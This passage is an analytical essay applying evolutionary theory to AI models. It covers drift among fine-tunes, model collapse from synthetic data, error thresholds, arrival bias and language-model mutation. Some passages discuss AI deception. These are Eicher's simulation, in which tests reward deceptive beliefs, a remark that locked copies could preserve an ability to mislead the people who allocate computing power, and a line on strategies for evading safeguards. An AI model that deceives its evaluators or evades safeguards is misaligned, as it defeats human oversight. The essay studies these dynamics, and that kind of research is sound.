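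This estimate is rough. It pools all years and all types of model, although a speech recogniser from 2022 does not compete with an image generator from 2025. Within one type and year, fine-tunes would probably share parents more often, which would make Ne even smaller. The estimate also errs in the opposite direction, because it treats all differences in success as luck. People presumably build on some models more than others partly because those models are better, and that part is selection if the fine-tunes inherit the qualities that made their parents popular.

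Even with an Ne of 150, selection could act on fairly small differences. A trait that raised the number of derivatives by 1% would have 2Ne × s = 3 and be about three times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral trait. Drift would outweigh selection only for advantages well below a third of one percent. Nobody appears to have measured how much any trait changes the number of derivatives a model gets, so it is unclear how many traits fall below that limit.

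The lineages are also too short for drift or selection to change much. Only about 21% of the fine-tunes had a recorded grandparent and 6% a great-grandparent, although a few families reached nearly 40 generations. With an effective population size of 150, drift removes about 3% of diversity in five generations. In the same time, a 1% selective advantage raises a trait's frequency from 50% to about 51%. The traits that the original base models had matter more than either process.

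Changes between parent and child were much larger than this. In 15% of parent–child links, the child had a different licence from its parent, and 84% of these changes followed a single ordering of the 20 most common licences, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Models also moved from supporting many languages towards English only. Children's model cards, the documents that describe them, were about half as long as their parents'. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg call such trends "drifts", but they are the opposite of random drift, which has no preferred direction.

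Comparing relatives gave the clearest evidence that these changes were not random. If every child differed from its parent at random, two siblings would resemble each other less than either resembled the parent. Siblings instead resembled each other more, because they had changed in similar ways. The comparison used each model's descriptive data, not its weights, so it may reflect uploaders' habits more than how the models behave. For example, some fine-tuning software writes model cards automatically.

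*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* attributes these trends to pressures from the market and from developers' habits. That may be right, but the trends happen between parent and child, so they belong mainly to the transmission term in the Price equation. They do not show that models with permissive licences or short documents leave more descendants.

Drift could matter more among frontier models because so few developers make them. Suppose that only five lineages compete, and that they behave very roughly like a Wright–Fisher population with N = 5. A neutral trait that starts in one lineage has a 20% chance of taking over. A 1% advantage raises that chance only to 20.8%. A 10% advantage raises it to about 29%, and a 10% disadvantage lowers it to about 13%. In such a small population, a trait that makes a model slightly harder to sell can spread because the developer that chose it happened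 to do well for other reasons.

If the selfish traits that Hendrycks fears brought an advantage of only 1%, selection would barely favour them in a population this small, but they could still spread by chance. A trait that made systems safer could also disappear by chance, even if customers slightly preferred it.

But many differences between AI models must be far larger than 1%. A developer that tests two candidates and releases the better one leaves the other with no descendants. For capability, cost and anything else that developers measure and care about, selection (natural or artificial) probably outweighs drift even among five lineages. Drift is more likely to determine traits that nobody tests and that hardly affect sales, such as the phrases a model uses most or its behaviour in rare situations.

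Noisy scores also introduce chance into automated search. Most agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine attempted no more than 60 programming tasks. An agent that can solve half of all such tasks will typically score six or seven percentage points above or below 50% on a random sample of 60. A child that is really two points better than its parent will therefore often score worse. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many.

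### Training on a model's own output

Drift can also act on the training data of AI models. Models write a growing share of the text on the internet, and developers train later models on some of that text. Here the population consists of words, phrases and facts, and a variant leaves copies when a model repeats it in text that a later model learns from.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which training is fully synthetic. The first model learns from real data. Each later model learns only from a dataset generated by the model before it, with the same training procedure at each step.

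In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) proves that for the simplest possible language model, this loop is exactly the Wright–Fisher process. The model records only how often each word occurs and generates text by drawing words at random with those frequencies. The number of words it draws, M, corresponds to the population size. If each generation learns from 100 words, diversity after 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its initial value.

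Rare words disappear first. A word with frequency p is missing from a sample of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. A word that makes up one in a thousand is missing from a sample of 1,000 about 37% of the time, but almost never from a sample of 10,000. Modern training sets are so large that common words won't be lost, but a fact that only a few documents mention is much more likely to be. If a synthetic dataset would mention it three times on average, there is a 5% chance that the dataset omits it.

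Large language models do more than count words, so Wright–Fisher fits them less closely, but *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) interprets their loss of diversity as fixation by drift. Riis also analysed models that predict each word from the few words before it. When the contexts that support a distinctive phrase drop out of the sample, such a model has to use shorter contexts, and its prose becomes more generic.

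*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, a 2024 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, made the problem famous. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement for that text, fine-tuned the next model on the replacement and repeated the process. Later models produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also made errors that the original would almost never have made. By the ninth generation, one continuation of a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance declined only slightly when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each generation.

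Drift only partly explains this decline, which researchers call model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up over the generations. Statistical approximation error comes from learning from a finite sample, and corresponds to drift. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution of the data, and functional approximation error arises when training does not find the best model available. Larger samples reduce the statistical error, but the other two can push successive models in a consistent direction, so they are more like biased copying.

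Later work found that keeping real data in the training set can prevent collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the point at which a model's predictions converge on a single word. It found that total collapse is unavoidable when training is fully synthetic, but that mixing in real data can prevent it if the synthetic share is small enough. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors kept growing when each new synthetic dataset replaced the last, but stayed below a fixed limit when they kept all the data, including the original.

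The word-counting model shows why both remedies work. Suppose each of the 100 words in every sample has a 10% chance of coming from the original text. A word that disappears can then return, much as gene flow can restore a lost variant. Diversity settles at about 95% of its original level instead of falling towards zero.

Accumulation slows the loss of diversity because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. In Riis's equations, replacing a share α of the text with M new words removes a fraction α²/M of diversity. If a corpus starts with 100 real words and grows by 100 synthetic ones each generation, α is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. The losses shrink fast enough that their total never exceeds 1%, however many generations pass.

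Synthetic data may still be harmful despite these results. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* warns that even a small proportion of it can induce collapse. This seems to conflict with the results partly because the review counts any progressive decline in performance as collapse, whereas total collapse requires the loss of nearly all diversity. Real training sets also fall between replacement and accumulation, because developers keep old text but filter it, and they cannot always tell which new text is synthetic.

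Selection can either oppose drift in this process or reinforce it. Riis compares two rules for deciding what enters the public record. If models publish whatever text they generate, the record loses all of its deeper structure, meaning structure that a model with a short memory could not reproduce. Some of that structure survives if text is instead selected for quality, correctness or novelty by a standard that requires it. In a simulation with an alphabet of five symbols, the measure of deeper structure fell to zero under the first rule but settled at 2.57 bits under the second.

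A filter can also reduce diversity while preserving what it selects for. Riis trained a model on stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to predict each word from the two before it, then retrained it on its own output for ten generations. Without a filter, rare contexts vanished. A filter that removed continuations likely to reach a dead end let the model keep using its full two-word memory for longer, but the text became more repetitive.

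### A simulation of alignment and values

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, claims that drift plays a large role in the evolution of AI models. In this simulation, a model is a collection of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal (how well it scores on a test) and a true value (how good its effects on the world are). A deceptive belief has a positive alignment signal but a negative true value. Models that do better on the test are more likely to become parents, and a setting called selection pressure determines how much more likely.

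In the simplest version, children were exact copies of their parents, and the outcome depended mostly on how closely alignment signals matched true values. Averaged over 50 runs, deceptive beliefs made up 34.7% of all beliefs at the end when the two were unrelated, and none when they matched perfectly. Selection pressure changed how fast the population settled, but the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21.4% at every level of pressure tested.

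Eicher concludes that without mutation, change comes mainly from genetic drift, and that starting conditions strongly determine the result. The second claim is well supported, but the first is doubtful. Drift does not change the average frequency of a trait across many runs. When alignment signals and true values are unrelated, a quarter of the beliefs should be deceptive at the start, so drift alone would leave the average near 25%. The average rose to 34.7% because the test favoured beliefs with a positive alignment signal, which deceptive beliefs have by definition.

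A better explanation is that selection ran out of variation. Parents passed on whole sets of beliefs unchanged, so the population could never do better than the best model present at the start. Weak selection took longer than strong selection to spread that model's descendants, but the result was similar. Chance mattered mainly in determining which combinations of beliefs existed at the start. A deceptive belief could spread because it belonged to a model that scored well for other reasons.

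Adding mutation, which swapped some of a child's beliefs for others from the full pool, changed this. Under the strongest selection reported for that version, the average test score reached 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But with mutation, true value fell slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083, as selection pressure increased, because the test rewarded deceptive beliefs as readily as good ones.

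Eicher then tried ways to improve the test. Making alignment signals track true values more closely over time cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points compared with the baseline, but test scores also fell. Combining this with mutation and new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs cut the share by 8.7 points and left test scores about the same. Eicher did not test these measures in pairs, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The simulation also fixes the true value of each belief in advance, but developers of real AI systems have no such values to check their tests against.

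## Copying errors that outrun selection

Copying errors can undo the effects of selection in a population of any size, whereas random drift weakens selection mainly in small populations. Most random changes to something that works make it worse, so selection has to remove damaged copies as fast as copying produces them.

### Mutation–selection balance

Suppose that each member of a large population has one parent, and that a useful trait breaks in a fraction u of all copies. Members with the broken version leave 1 − s copies for every copy that the others leave, and nothing repairs the trait. If p is the frequency of the broken version, average fitness is 1 − sp. In each generation errors multiply the share of the intact version by 1 − u, while selection divides it by 1 − sp. The two effects cancel when

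p = u/s

If one copy in 10,000 breaks and the damage reduces fitness by 1%, 1% of the population will have the broken version. In the earlier example, 10% of copies lose the trait and are a sixth less fit than carriers, so u/s is 60%. The remaining 40% have the trait, which matches the result from the Price equation.

When u is larger than s, no such balance exists. The intact version disappears even though it is fitter, however large the population.

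At the balance, average fitness is 1 − u, which does not depend on s. Milder damage reduces each carrier's fitness less but becomes more common, and the two effects offset each other. On this classical account, a population benefits if its errors become rarer but not if they become less harmful. Experiments with viruses have since shown an exception.

### The error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how long a sequence could be before errors destroyed it. He was studying the first molecules that copied themselves, which could not correct copying errors.

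Let the sequence have L units, each with a probability u of coming out wrong. A whole copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, or about e^(−uL). Suppose the correct sequence reproduces σ times as fast as defective ones, and that errors almost never restore it. Then it leaves σe^(−uL) perfect copies for each copy that a defective sequence leaves. It persists only if this number is above 1, which means

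L < ln(σ)/u

With σ = 10 and u = 0.01, the limit is about 230 units. The correct sequence makes up about 30% of the population at a length of 100 and 4% at 200, and it vanishes beyond 230.

Accuracy matters much more than fitness because the limit depends only on the logarithm of σ. Raising σ from 10 to 100 doubles the limit to 460 units, while cutting the error rate by a factor of ten instead raises it to 2,300. Accurate copying requires machinery, such as error-correcting enzymes, that only a long sequence can encode, but a long sequence can't survive without accurate copying. This problem is known as Eigen's paradox. In *Evolutionary Constraints to Viroid Evolution*, Elena, Gómez and Daròs (2009) argue that it still limits viroids, plant pathogens that consist of a short piece of RNA.

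RNA viruses seem to have genomes fairly close to the maximum length. They miscopy between one letter in 1,000 and one in 100,000, according to *Molecular Basis for a Lack of Correlation between Viral Fitness and Cell Killing Capacity*. *Pioneering role of RNA in the early evolution of life* puts most of their genomes between 2,000 and 25,000 letters, with a few as long as 40,000. For one error in 10,000 letters and σ = 10, Eigen's formula allows up to 23,000 letters. The match is only rough because the value of σ is assumed.

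A population that crosses the error threshold loses its best sequence but may not die out. Whether it does depends on how many working offspring each member leaves. Sniegowski (2017) explains this in lecture slides on "lethal mutagenesis", which means killing a virus by raising its error rate. If each copy acquires U harmful mutations on average, a fraction e^(−U) acquires none. If each member would leave b offspring without mutation, the population dies out when be^(−U) falls below 1. For b = 10, this happens when U exceeds about 2.3.

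Selection still acts beyond the error threshold, so it is slightly misleading to say that it stops working there. In *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) use a simple model to show that the defective sequences, taken as a group, have the same effective fitness as the correct one at the threshold. At higher error rates, the group has the higher effective fitness, because a miscopied defective sequence still belongs to it. They also note that the threshold exists only in some fitness landscapes.

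### Muller's ratchet

Errors can also accumulate below the threshold if the population is small. In 1964 the geneticist Hermann Muller described how this happens in organisms that reproduce without sex. Some members carry no harmful mutations, and others carry one or more. If by chance none of the mutation-free members reproduce, their line ends, and only a rare reverse mutation could recreate it. Members with one mutation are then the fittest, until chance removes them too. Each loss is like a click of a ratchet, which turns only one way. Sexual organisms can escape this because two parents with different mutations can have a child with neither.

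The ratchet turns faster when the group with the fewest harmful mutations is smaller. If each mutation reduces fitness by s, mutation and selection keep a fraction e^(−U/s) of a large population free of harmful mutations. With U = 0.3 and s = 0.05, that fraction is 0.25%. A population of a million has about 2,500 such members, but a population of 1,000 has only two or three and will soon lose them. If the accumulated damage also shrinks the population, drift becomes stronger and the ratchet turns faster still. This feedback is called mutational meltdown and can end in extinction. Sniegowski notes that large populations and beneficial mutations can slow or stop both the ratchet and the meltdown.

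Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, measured an extreme version of the ratchet in vesicular stomatitis virus. They grew 24 separate lines of each of two strains for about 25 generations, repeatedly restarting every line from a single plaque, the small patch of dead cells that usually descends from one virus particle. This gave selection little chance to remove harmful mutations, and average fitness fell in both strains.

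Harmful mutations reduced fitness about four times as fast in strain A as in strain B, as estimated by multiplying the mutation rate by the average loss of fitness per mutation. The rates were not detectably different, at 0.06 harmful mutations per genome per generation in A and 0.11 in B, but the average mutation reduced fitness by 44% in A and only 6% in B. The experiment could not produce a meltdown, because the researchers set the population size.

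### Survival of the flattest

When mutations are frequent enough, a variant that tolerates them can outcompete one that reproduces faster, an effect biologists call survival of the flattest. In a fitness landscape, the faster variant sits on a high, narrow peak, and most of its mutated offspring fall on the steep slopes and reproduce poorly. The slower variant sits on a low, broad peak, where mutated offspring do nearly as well as their parent.

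Harris gives a formula for the simplest case. Fitness has a maximum of f_max and falls away in every direction along a bell curve of width w. Mutation moves each offspring a random distance, typically m along each of d dimensions, where a dimension is a trait that can vary independently. Selection pulls the population towards the peak and mutation spreads it out again until the two balance. If ν = m²/w², the population then grows each generation by a factor of

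λ = f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

In two dimensions, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation (ν = 1) has a growth factor of 0.76, so its population shrinks. A peak of height 1.5 that is ten times as wide (ν = 0.01) has a growth factor of 1.36. If mutations become a tenth as large, the factors rise to 1.81 for the higher peak and 1.49 for the broader one, so the higher peak's population grows faster. Extra dimensions lower the growth factor because a mutation can go wrong in more ways. In ten dimensions, with mutations of the original size, even the broader peak has a growth factor of only 0.91.

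*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (Wilke, Wang and colleagues, 2001) reports the first experimental test, which used computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time. Wilke and colleagues evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the main type that evolved at the low rate reproduced more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. Wilke and colleagues made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates, and in every pair the slower-reproducing type won once the rate was high enough.

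The switch came at an average of 1.39 mutations per genome. The original experiment used the same starting priorities in every contest between a given pair of programs. When Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) drew new priorities for each contest in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, the average rose to 2.05, and one pair showed no clear pattern. RNA viruses usually make about one mutation per genome or fewer, so Comas and colleagues doubted that the result would apply to these viruses.

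Sanjuán and colleagues answered part of this doubt with their two virus strains. A had the fittest individuals, but its fitness varied much more between individuals than B's did. A won in ordinary competition, but its advantage shrank as the researchers added more of the mutagen 5-fluorouracil, and B won at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen also shifted the competition in B's favour. The classical account cannot explain this, because B's advantage was that each mutation reduced its fitness only a little. B probably wasn't more resistant to the drug, since it still carried more mutations than A after treatment. But the viruses needed a chemical to reach such error rates, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs in nature.

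Codoñer, Darós and colleagues (2006), in *The Fittest versus the Flattest*, saw the same reversal between two species of viroid. A fast-growing, uniform species won under good conditions, but a slow-growing, variable one won when the mutation rate was higher. This is weaker evidence than the virus experiment because the two species differ in many ways besides robustness.

A flat fitness peak is an advantage only when copying errors are common enough. In the simulations in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat peaks in every contest but one, and the steep-peak population that lost was already close to its error threshold.

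### Exact copies of AI models

All of these mechanisms depend on copying errors, but an AI model stored as a file can be copied without any. A computer can check the copy by comparing its checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, with the original's. If the checksums differ, the computer copies the file again. A randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10^77 of matching a 256-bit checksum.

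By Eigen's formula, selection can preserve a variant with a fitness advantage of only 1% in a file of 10 trillion bits (1.25 terabytes) if copying errors stay below about one in 10^15 bits. Copying that is checked for errors easily meets that standard. Eigen's paradox does not arise either, because the copying software is separate from the model and adds nothing to the length of its file. Muller's ratchet cannot operate while anyone keeps a good copy, and robustness to copying errors gives a model no advantage if no copy is ever damaged.

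If random changes did reach a model's weights, they would probably do some harm, but there is little evidence of how much. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (Kruijssen, 2026) proves that once a model has the lowest expected error its design allows, random changes cannot improve it on average while its task stays the same. Random changes can help a group of models when the task changes unpredictably. In tests on artificial data, a mutated model was the best available after about 80% of these task changes. But the tests used linear regression models, which are far simpler than neural networks.

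Compression commonly rounds a model's weights to fewer digits, which resembles a small random change to all of them. Most of Granite 3.1's direct descendants were compressed versions, which suggests that large models tolerate small changes across many weights. A large change to one important weight could still do serious damage.

### Successors that differ from their parents

Exact copying does not improve a model. New models come from retraining, distillation (training one model to imitate another's output) or, in future, systems that rewrite themselves. A successor may differ from its parent far more than a virus differs from its own. Harris expects that advanced AI systems may design descendants that share little with them after a single generation.

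Eigen's formula does not apply directly to such successors, because retraining does not copy a model unit by unit, but the condition behind it still applies. If a successor keeps a trait with probability Q, and nothing restores the trait once it is lost, models with the trait must leave more than 1/Q times as many successors as models without it for the trait to persist. Derivative models on Hugging Face change their licence at a rate of 15%. If a licence were lost at that rate and never returned, it would need an advantage of about 18% to survive. An advantage of 1% could outweigh drift in that population but would be far too small to offset this loss.

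Traits with many parts are harder to keep. If a behaviour depends on 20 features and each has an independent 95% chance of surviving retraining, all 20 survive only 36% of the time. The behaviour would need an advantage of almost 2.8 to 1 to offset these losses. This applies equally to elaborate safeguards and elaborate strategies for evading them. But the calculation will often underestimate how well traits survive, because similar data and training methods can recreate a trait that a parent had, and developers can test for the traits they want to keep.

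Selection can also make copying more accurate. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved 1,000 small neural networks that had to copy themselves. Each network had a genotype of 100 bits, which a separate decoder turned into code for the network's architecture. Offspring did not inherit weights, so every network trained from scratch to recognise handwritten digits and to copy genotypes. How well a network recognised digits determined how many offspring it had. Any mistake it made in copying its own genotype became a mutation.

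At first the networks made between two and seven errors per copy. After 6,000 generations the average was 0.04, partly because variants that gave more of their training to copying had spread. In one network, a mutation that moved a layer from copying to digit recognition raised accuracy on digits from 93% to 96%, but it also raised errors from below 0.02 to 5.5 per copy, and only 6% of the network's offspring worked. Lethal mutations also became rarer over the run, which Shvartzman and Ram interpret as survival of the flattest.

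The table sets these error rates beside estimates for three viruses that Comas and colleagues compiled.

| What is copied | Length | Average errors per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Vesicular stomatitis virus | 11,200 letters | 1.07 |
| Poliovirus | 7,400 letters | 0.81 |
| HIV-1 | 9,200 letters | 0.22 |
| Self-copying networks, first generations | 100 bits | 2 to 7 |
| Self-copying networks, last generations | 100 bits | 0.04 |
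| AI model copied as a checked file | Up to trillions of bits | Effectively 0 |

Shvartzman and Ram helped the networks by training the decoder to tolerate small errors, and a self-designing AI system might lack that help. The networks also made 2.3 times as many copying errors when they received random images instead of digits for their other task. A system that designs its successors while doing other work might have a similar weakness.

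Muller's ratchet is less likely to affect remade systems, since it requires losses that nobody can reverse. Developers can restore an older model, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every working agent in its archive. The danger is greater for traits that nobody tests, because developers who don't notice a loss have no reason to reverse it.

Survival of the flattest applies only partly to AI systems that design their successors. Harris's formula assumes that a mutation in one direction is as likely as its reverse, which Harris considers wrong for such systems. But a system's success still depends on what its descendants are like as well as on its own fitness. Harris measures this with the "lineage exponent", the geometric mean, over many generations, of the average fitness in a lineage. If that average alternates between 2 and 0.5, the exponent is 1, and a lineage whose average stays at 1.2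 will eventually outnumber it. Without further assumptions, a population of self-designing systems can become less fit in every generation.

A little exact copying is enough to change this. Harris supposes that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only exact copies of itself. If fitness has an upper limit, the population's average fitness then approaches the highest fitness of any reachable design. Suppose a program with a fitness of 2 makes a tenth of its successors locked copies, and the rest are redesigned versions whose lines have a fitness of 0.5. The locked copies grow from 10% of the population to 64% after two generations and 99% after five.

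Locking is a strong assumption. If programs have only a one-in-ten chance of producing a successor at least as fit as themselves, Harris can guarantee only that long-run growth is at least a tenth of the best reachable fitness. If fitness has no upper limit, new designs can keep overtaking the locked copies even though most of the new designs' successors fail. The model also leaves out drift, so a locked copy never disappears by chance while it is still rare. Locking also preserves whatever gained a program its computing power, which could include an ability to mislead the people who allocate it.

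## Constraint and bias in new variants

Mutation can damage traits that already work, but it also supplies every new variant that selection acts on. A population may miss a fitter variant because that variant never arises, or because a less fit one arises first.

### Physical, developmental and historical constraint

A constraint is a limit on which variants can arise. Some constraints are physical. If an animal doubles in height, width and length, its weight increases eightfold but the cross-sectional area of its leg bones increases only fourfold, and no mutation can change that ratio.

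Other constraints are historical, because evolution has to start from what already exists. In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and returns to the throat, a detour of several metres. This route was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors and grew longer as necks did. A direct route would probably need a large change in how the embryo forms, with no intermediate forms that work.

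Developmental constraints come from how an organism grows. In *Developmental Constraints and Evolution* (1985), John Maynard Smith and colleagues defined them broadly to include both limits on the variants that development can produce and biases toward some variants over others.

Biologists had already begun to argue about how much such limits explain. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues invented an adaptive purpose for every trait. They compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the triangular spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on four arches. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the spaces existed to hold them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later replied that builders can fill those corners in several ways, and may have picked this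 one because it suits mosaics.

The mammalian neck shows how hard it can be to separate constraint from selection. Nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, including mice and giraffes, while swans have more than twenty. A giraffe's neck is long because each of its seven bones is long. Other numbers do arise in mammals, so seven is not a strict limit on what their development can produce. Some people have a rib on the seventh neck vertebra, which makes it partly a chest vertebra. The biologist Frietson Galis found that such ribs are much more common among stillborn babies and children with certain cancers, probably because the genes that determine the number of vertebrae also affect other parts of the embryo's development.

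An adaptationist can therefore say that selection keeps the number of neck vertebrae at seven by removing the exceptions before birth. That explanation seems right for necks, but it works less well for centipedes, whose adults almost always have an odd number of pairs of legs. It seems more likely that centipede development rarely produces an even number than that 21 or 23 pairs are fitter than 22.

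A more general adaptationist objection came from Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman, who argued in 1993 that invoking developmental constraint merely restates that development shapes variation, without explaining how development's tendencies could overcome selection.

### Arrival bias

In 2001, Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus proposed an explanation of how biased mutation can influence the direction of evolution. If several variants would each be an improvement, the one that arises most often has the best chance of spreading first, an effect called arrival bias. Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane had long before dismissed biased mutation as a cause of evolutionary direction, because mutation is usually too rare to push a population against selection. Their objection doesn't apply to arrival bias, because selection favours all of the variants involved.

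Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, compares evolution to a blind robot climbing a mountain. The robot reaches out at random for a hold, then decides whether to shift its weight there. If it accepts higher holds more readily, it climbs. If its left arm is also longer, it reaches more holds on the left and climbs up and to the left.

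Suppose two helpful variants arise at rates u1 and u2 per member per generation and have selection coefficients s1 and s2. In a population of N, the first variant arises Nu1 times per generation, and each new copy has a probability of about 2s1 of reaching fixation. The second has corresponding values. Dividing one product by the other gives the odds that the first variant wins:

odds = (u1/u2) × (s1/s2)

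A variant that is half as advantageous as another but arises ten times as often spreads through the population five times as often. This factor of five does not depend on population size. It also does not depend on the overall strength of selection, because doubling both selection coefficients leaves their ratio unchanged.

Stoltzfus checked this by simulating populations in which the rarer variant had an advantage of 2% and the more common one had an advantage of 1%. In populations of 100 and 1,000, the results matched the formula. Varying the strength of selection 200-fold made no difference, and lowering the mutation rates brought the results closer to the formula. In mutation–selection balance, by contrast, damage becomes common only when errors are frequent or selection is weak.

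The formula fails when the population already contains both variants. Stoltzfus compares this case to a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, where a customer who prefers cherry takes cherry. He compares waiting for new mutations to a conveyor belt that carries five plates of salmon for every plate of tuna. A hungry customer who prefers tuna will often take salmon, because the two seldom pass together. In the simulations, starting with both variants at a frequency of just 0.5% removed nearly all the effect of mutation bias.

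A small difference in fitness has time to add up in the buffet case. If one variant has a 2% advantage and the other 1%, the ratio of the first to the second grows by about 1% each generation. Even if the less fit variant starts ten times as common, the fitter one overtakes it after about 234 generations, as long as neither disappears by chance first.

The objection that selection decides the outcome when variation is plentiful is therefore correct, and the dispute is about how often variation is plentiful. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) describes simulations that tested different levels of mutation supply, which is population size times mutation rate. Mutation bias had its full effect when the supply was about 0.0001 per generation. Most of the effect disappeared as the supply rose from 0.01 to 1, because several helpful variants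 were then often present at once and competed.

### Building and breaking a hotspot

Horton, Flanagan and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on arrival bias in *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution* (2021). They took two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to swim and put them under conditions that favoured swimming. In more than 95% of the lines from one strain, the same change to a single DNA letter restored swimming. The other strain recovered through many different mutations.

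Horton and colleagues traced the contrast between the strains to six DNA differences that do not affect the protein the gene encodes. In one strain, these differences created a hotspot, a place where a particular mutation happens unusually often. When the researchers removed the hotspot, that strain stopped relying on the single change, and when they built the hotspot into the other strain, that strain began to. Because the protein stayed the same, a difference in which mutations arose explains the contrast much better than a difference in their fitness.

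A hotspot can also speed up adaptation. In *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments*, the strain with the hotspot regained the ability to swim in two to six days, while the strain without it took three to thirteen. The quickest solution was not always the best one, as the title indicates.

Hotspots are extreme cases, but ordinary mutation rates can have a similar effect. Cano and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which bacteria evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin. Among the 11 resistance mutations with known rates, mutation rate varied 30-fold, while the expected chance of fixation varied only about twofold. The two mutations that evolved most often were in the middle of the fitness range. *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation* (Stoltzfus and McCandlish, 2017) reports the same tendency across many cases in nature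 and the laboratory, with types of DNA change that arise more often over-represented among repeated adaptations.

A lasting bias in new variants gradually uses up the improvements it makes easy to find. In the bacterium *E. coli*, about 54% of single-letter mutations are of a type called transitions, compared with 33% if all changes were equally likely. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, engineered strains with biases ranging from 97% transitions to 98% of the other type. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, a review that covers work by Agashe's group, reports that strains with an exaggerated natural bias had up to ten times fewer helpful mutations available. Strains with the opposite bias had a wider range of them available.

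### Language-model mutation without selection

Automated search systems use language models to propose changes to programs, so any tendencies in the models' proposals could bias which programs arise. Ordinary runs cannot isolate this bias, because selection acts at the same time. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) therefore removed selection in *Mutation Without Variation*. They gave a model a short program, asked for a modified version, accepted any valid answer and repeated the process 300 times.

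The programs controlled an agent on a grid. A typical one turns the agent left at a wall and otherwise moves it forward, then keeps turning it right until it faces a resource. Gurkan and colleagues counted how many distinct programs each chain visited. They also counted distinct "skeletons", which keep a program's structure but omit details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs, for a total of 150 chains. For comparison, another 150 chains used a standard random method that replaces part of a program with randomly generated code. In 71% of the language-model chains, the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs in 300 steps. In 87%, it produced fewer than 20 distinct skeletons, so more than 93% of the steps in those chains returned to a structure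 already visited.

Gurkan and colleagues then ran 30 more chains for each of four prompts. The table compares their average results with those of random mutation.

| Source of changes | Distinct programs in 300 steps | Distinct skeletons in 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | About 270 | About 143 |
| Prompt for exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Prompt for minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
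| Prompt for slight restructuring | 44 | 16 |
| Prompt for a small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

Some of this gap comes from the experiment's design, because three of the four prompts call for small changes, whereas the random method can replace most of a program in one step. But small steps alone would not make a chain keep returning to the same place, as many of these did. In one example, the model alternated between two programs for most of the run.

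Variety also differed between models. Among the seven tested, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning enabled produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in both model families where the comparison was possible. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain per model and prompt, so the ranking is tentative. The model with the most variety converged only weakly, so it is risky to extend the result to today's most capable models.

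The experiment also used one tiny programming language and did not account for what the programs did, so programs with similar structures might behave differently. More variety is not always better, since most random code is useless. However, Pelleriti and colleagues saw a related pattern in realistic searches with selection, where language models kept adding back lines they had deleted earlier.

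### Fitness effects in AI architectures

*Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) compiles 935 ablation experiments from 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component of a neural network and measure the change in performance. The paper treats each ablation as a mutation and the change in performance as its effect on fitness.

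Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68% reduced performance, 19% had little effect and 13% improved it. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, 1% to 6% of mutations are helpful. The distribution of effects had a similar shape in AI and biology, with many small effects and a few very harmful ones. Spiro concludes that the statistics of evolution depend on the landscape of possible designs, not on whether the search is blind or deliberate.

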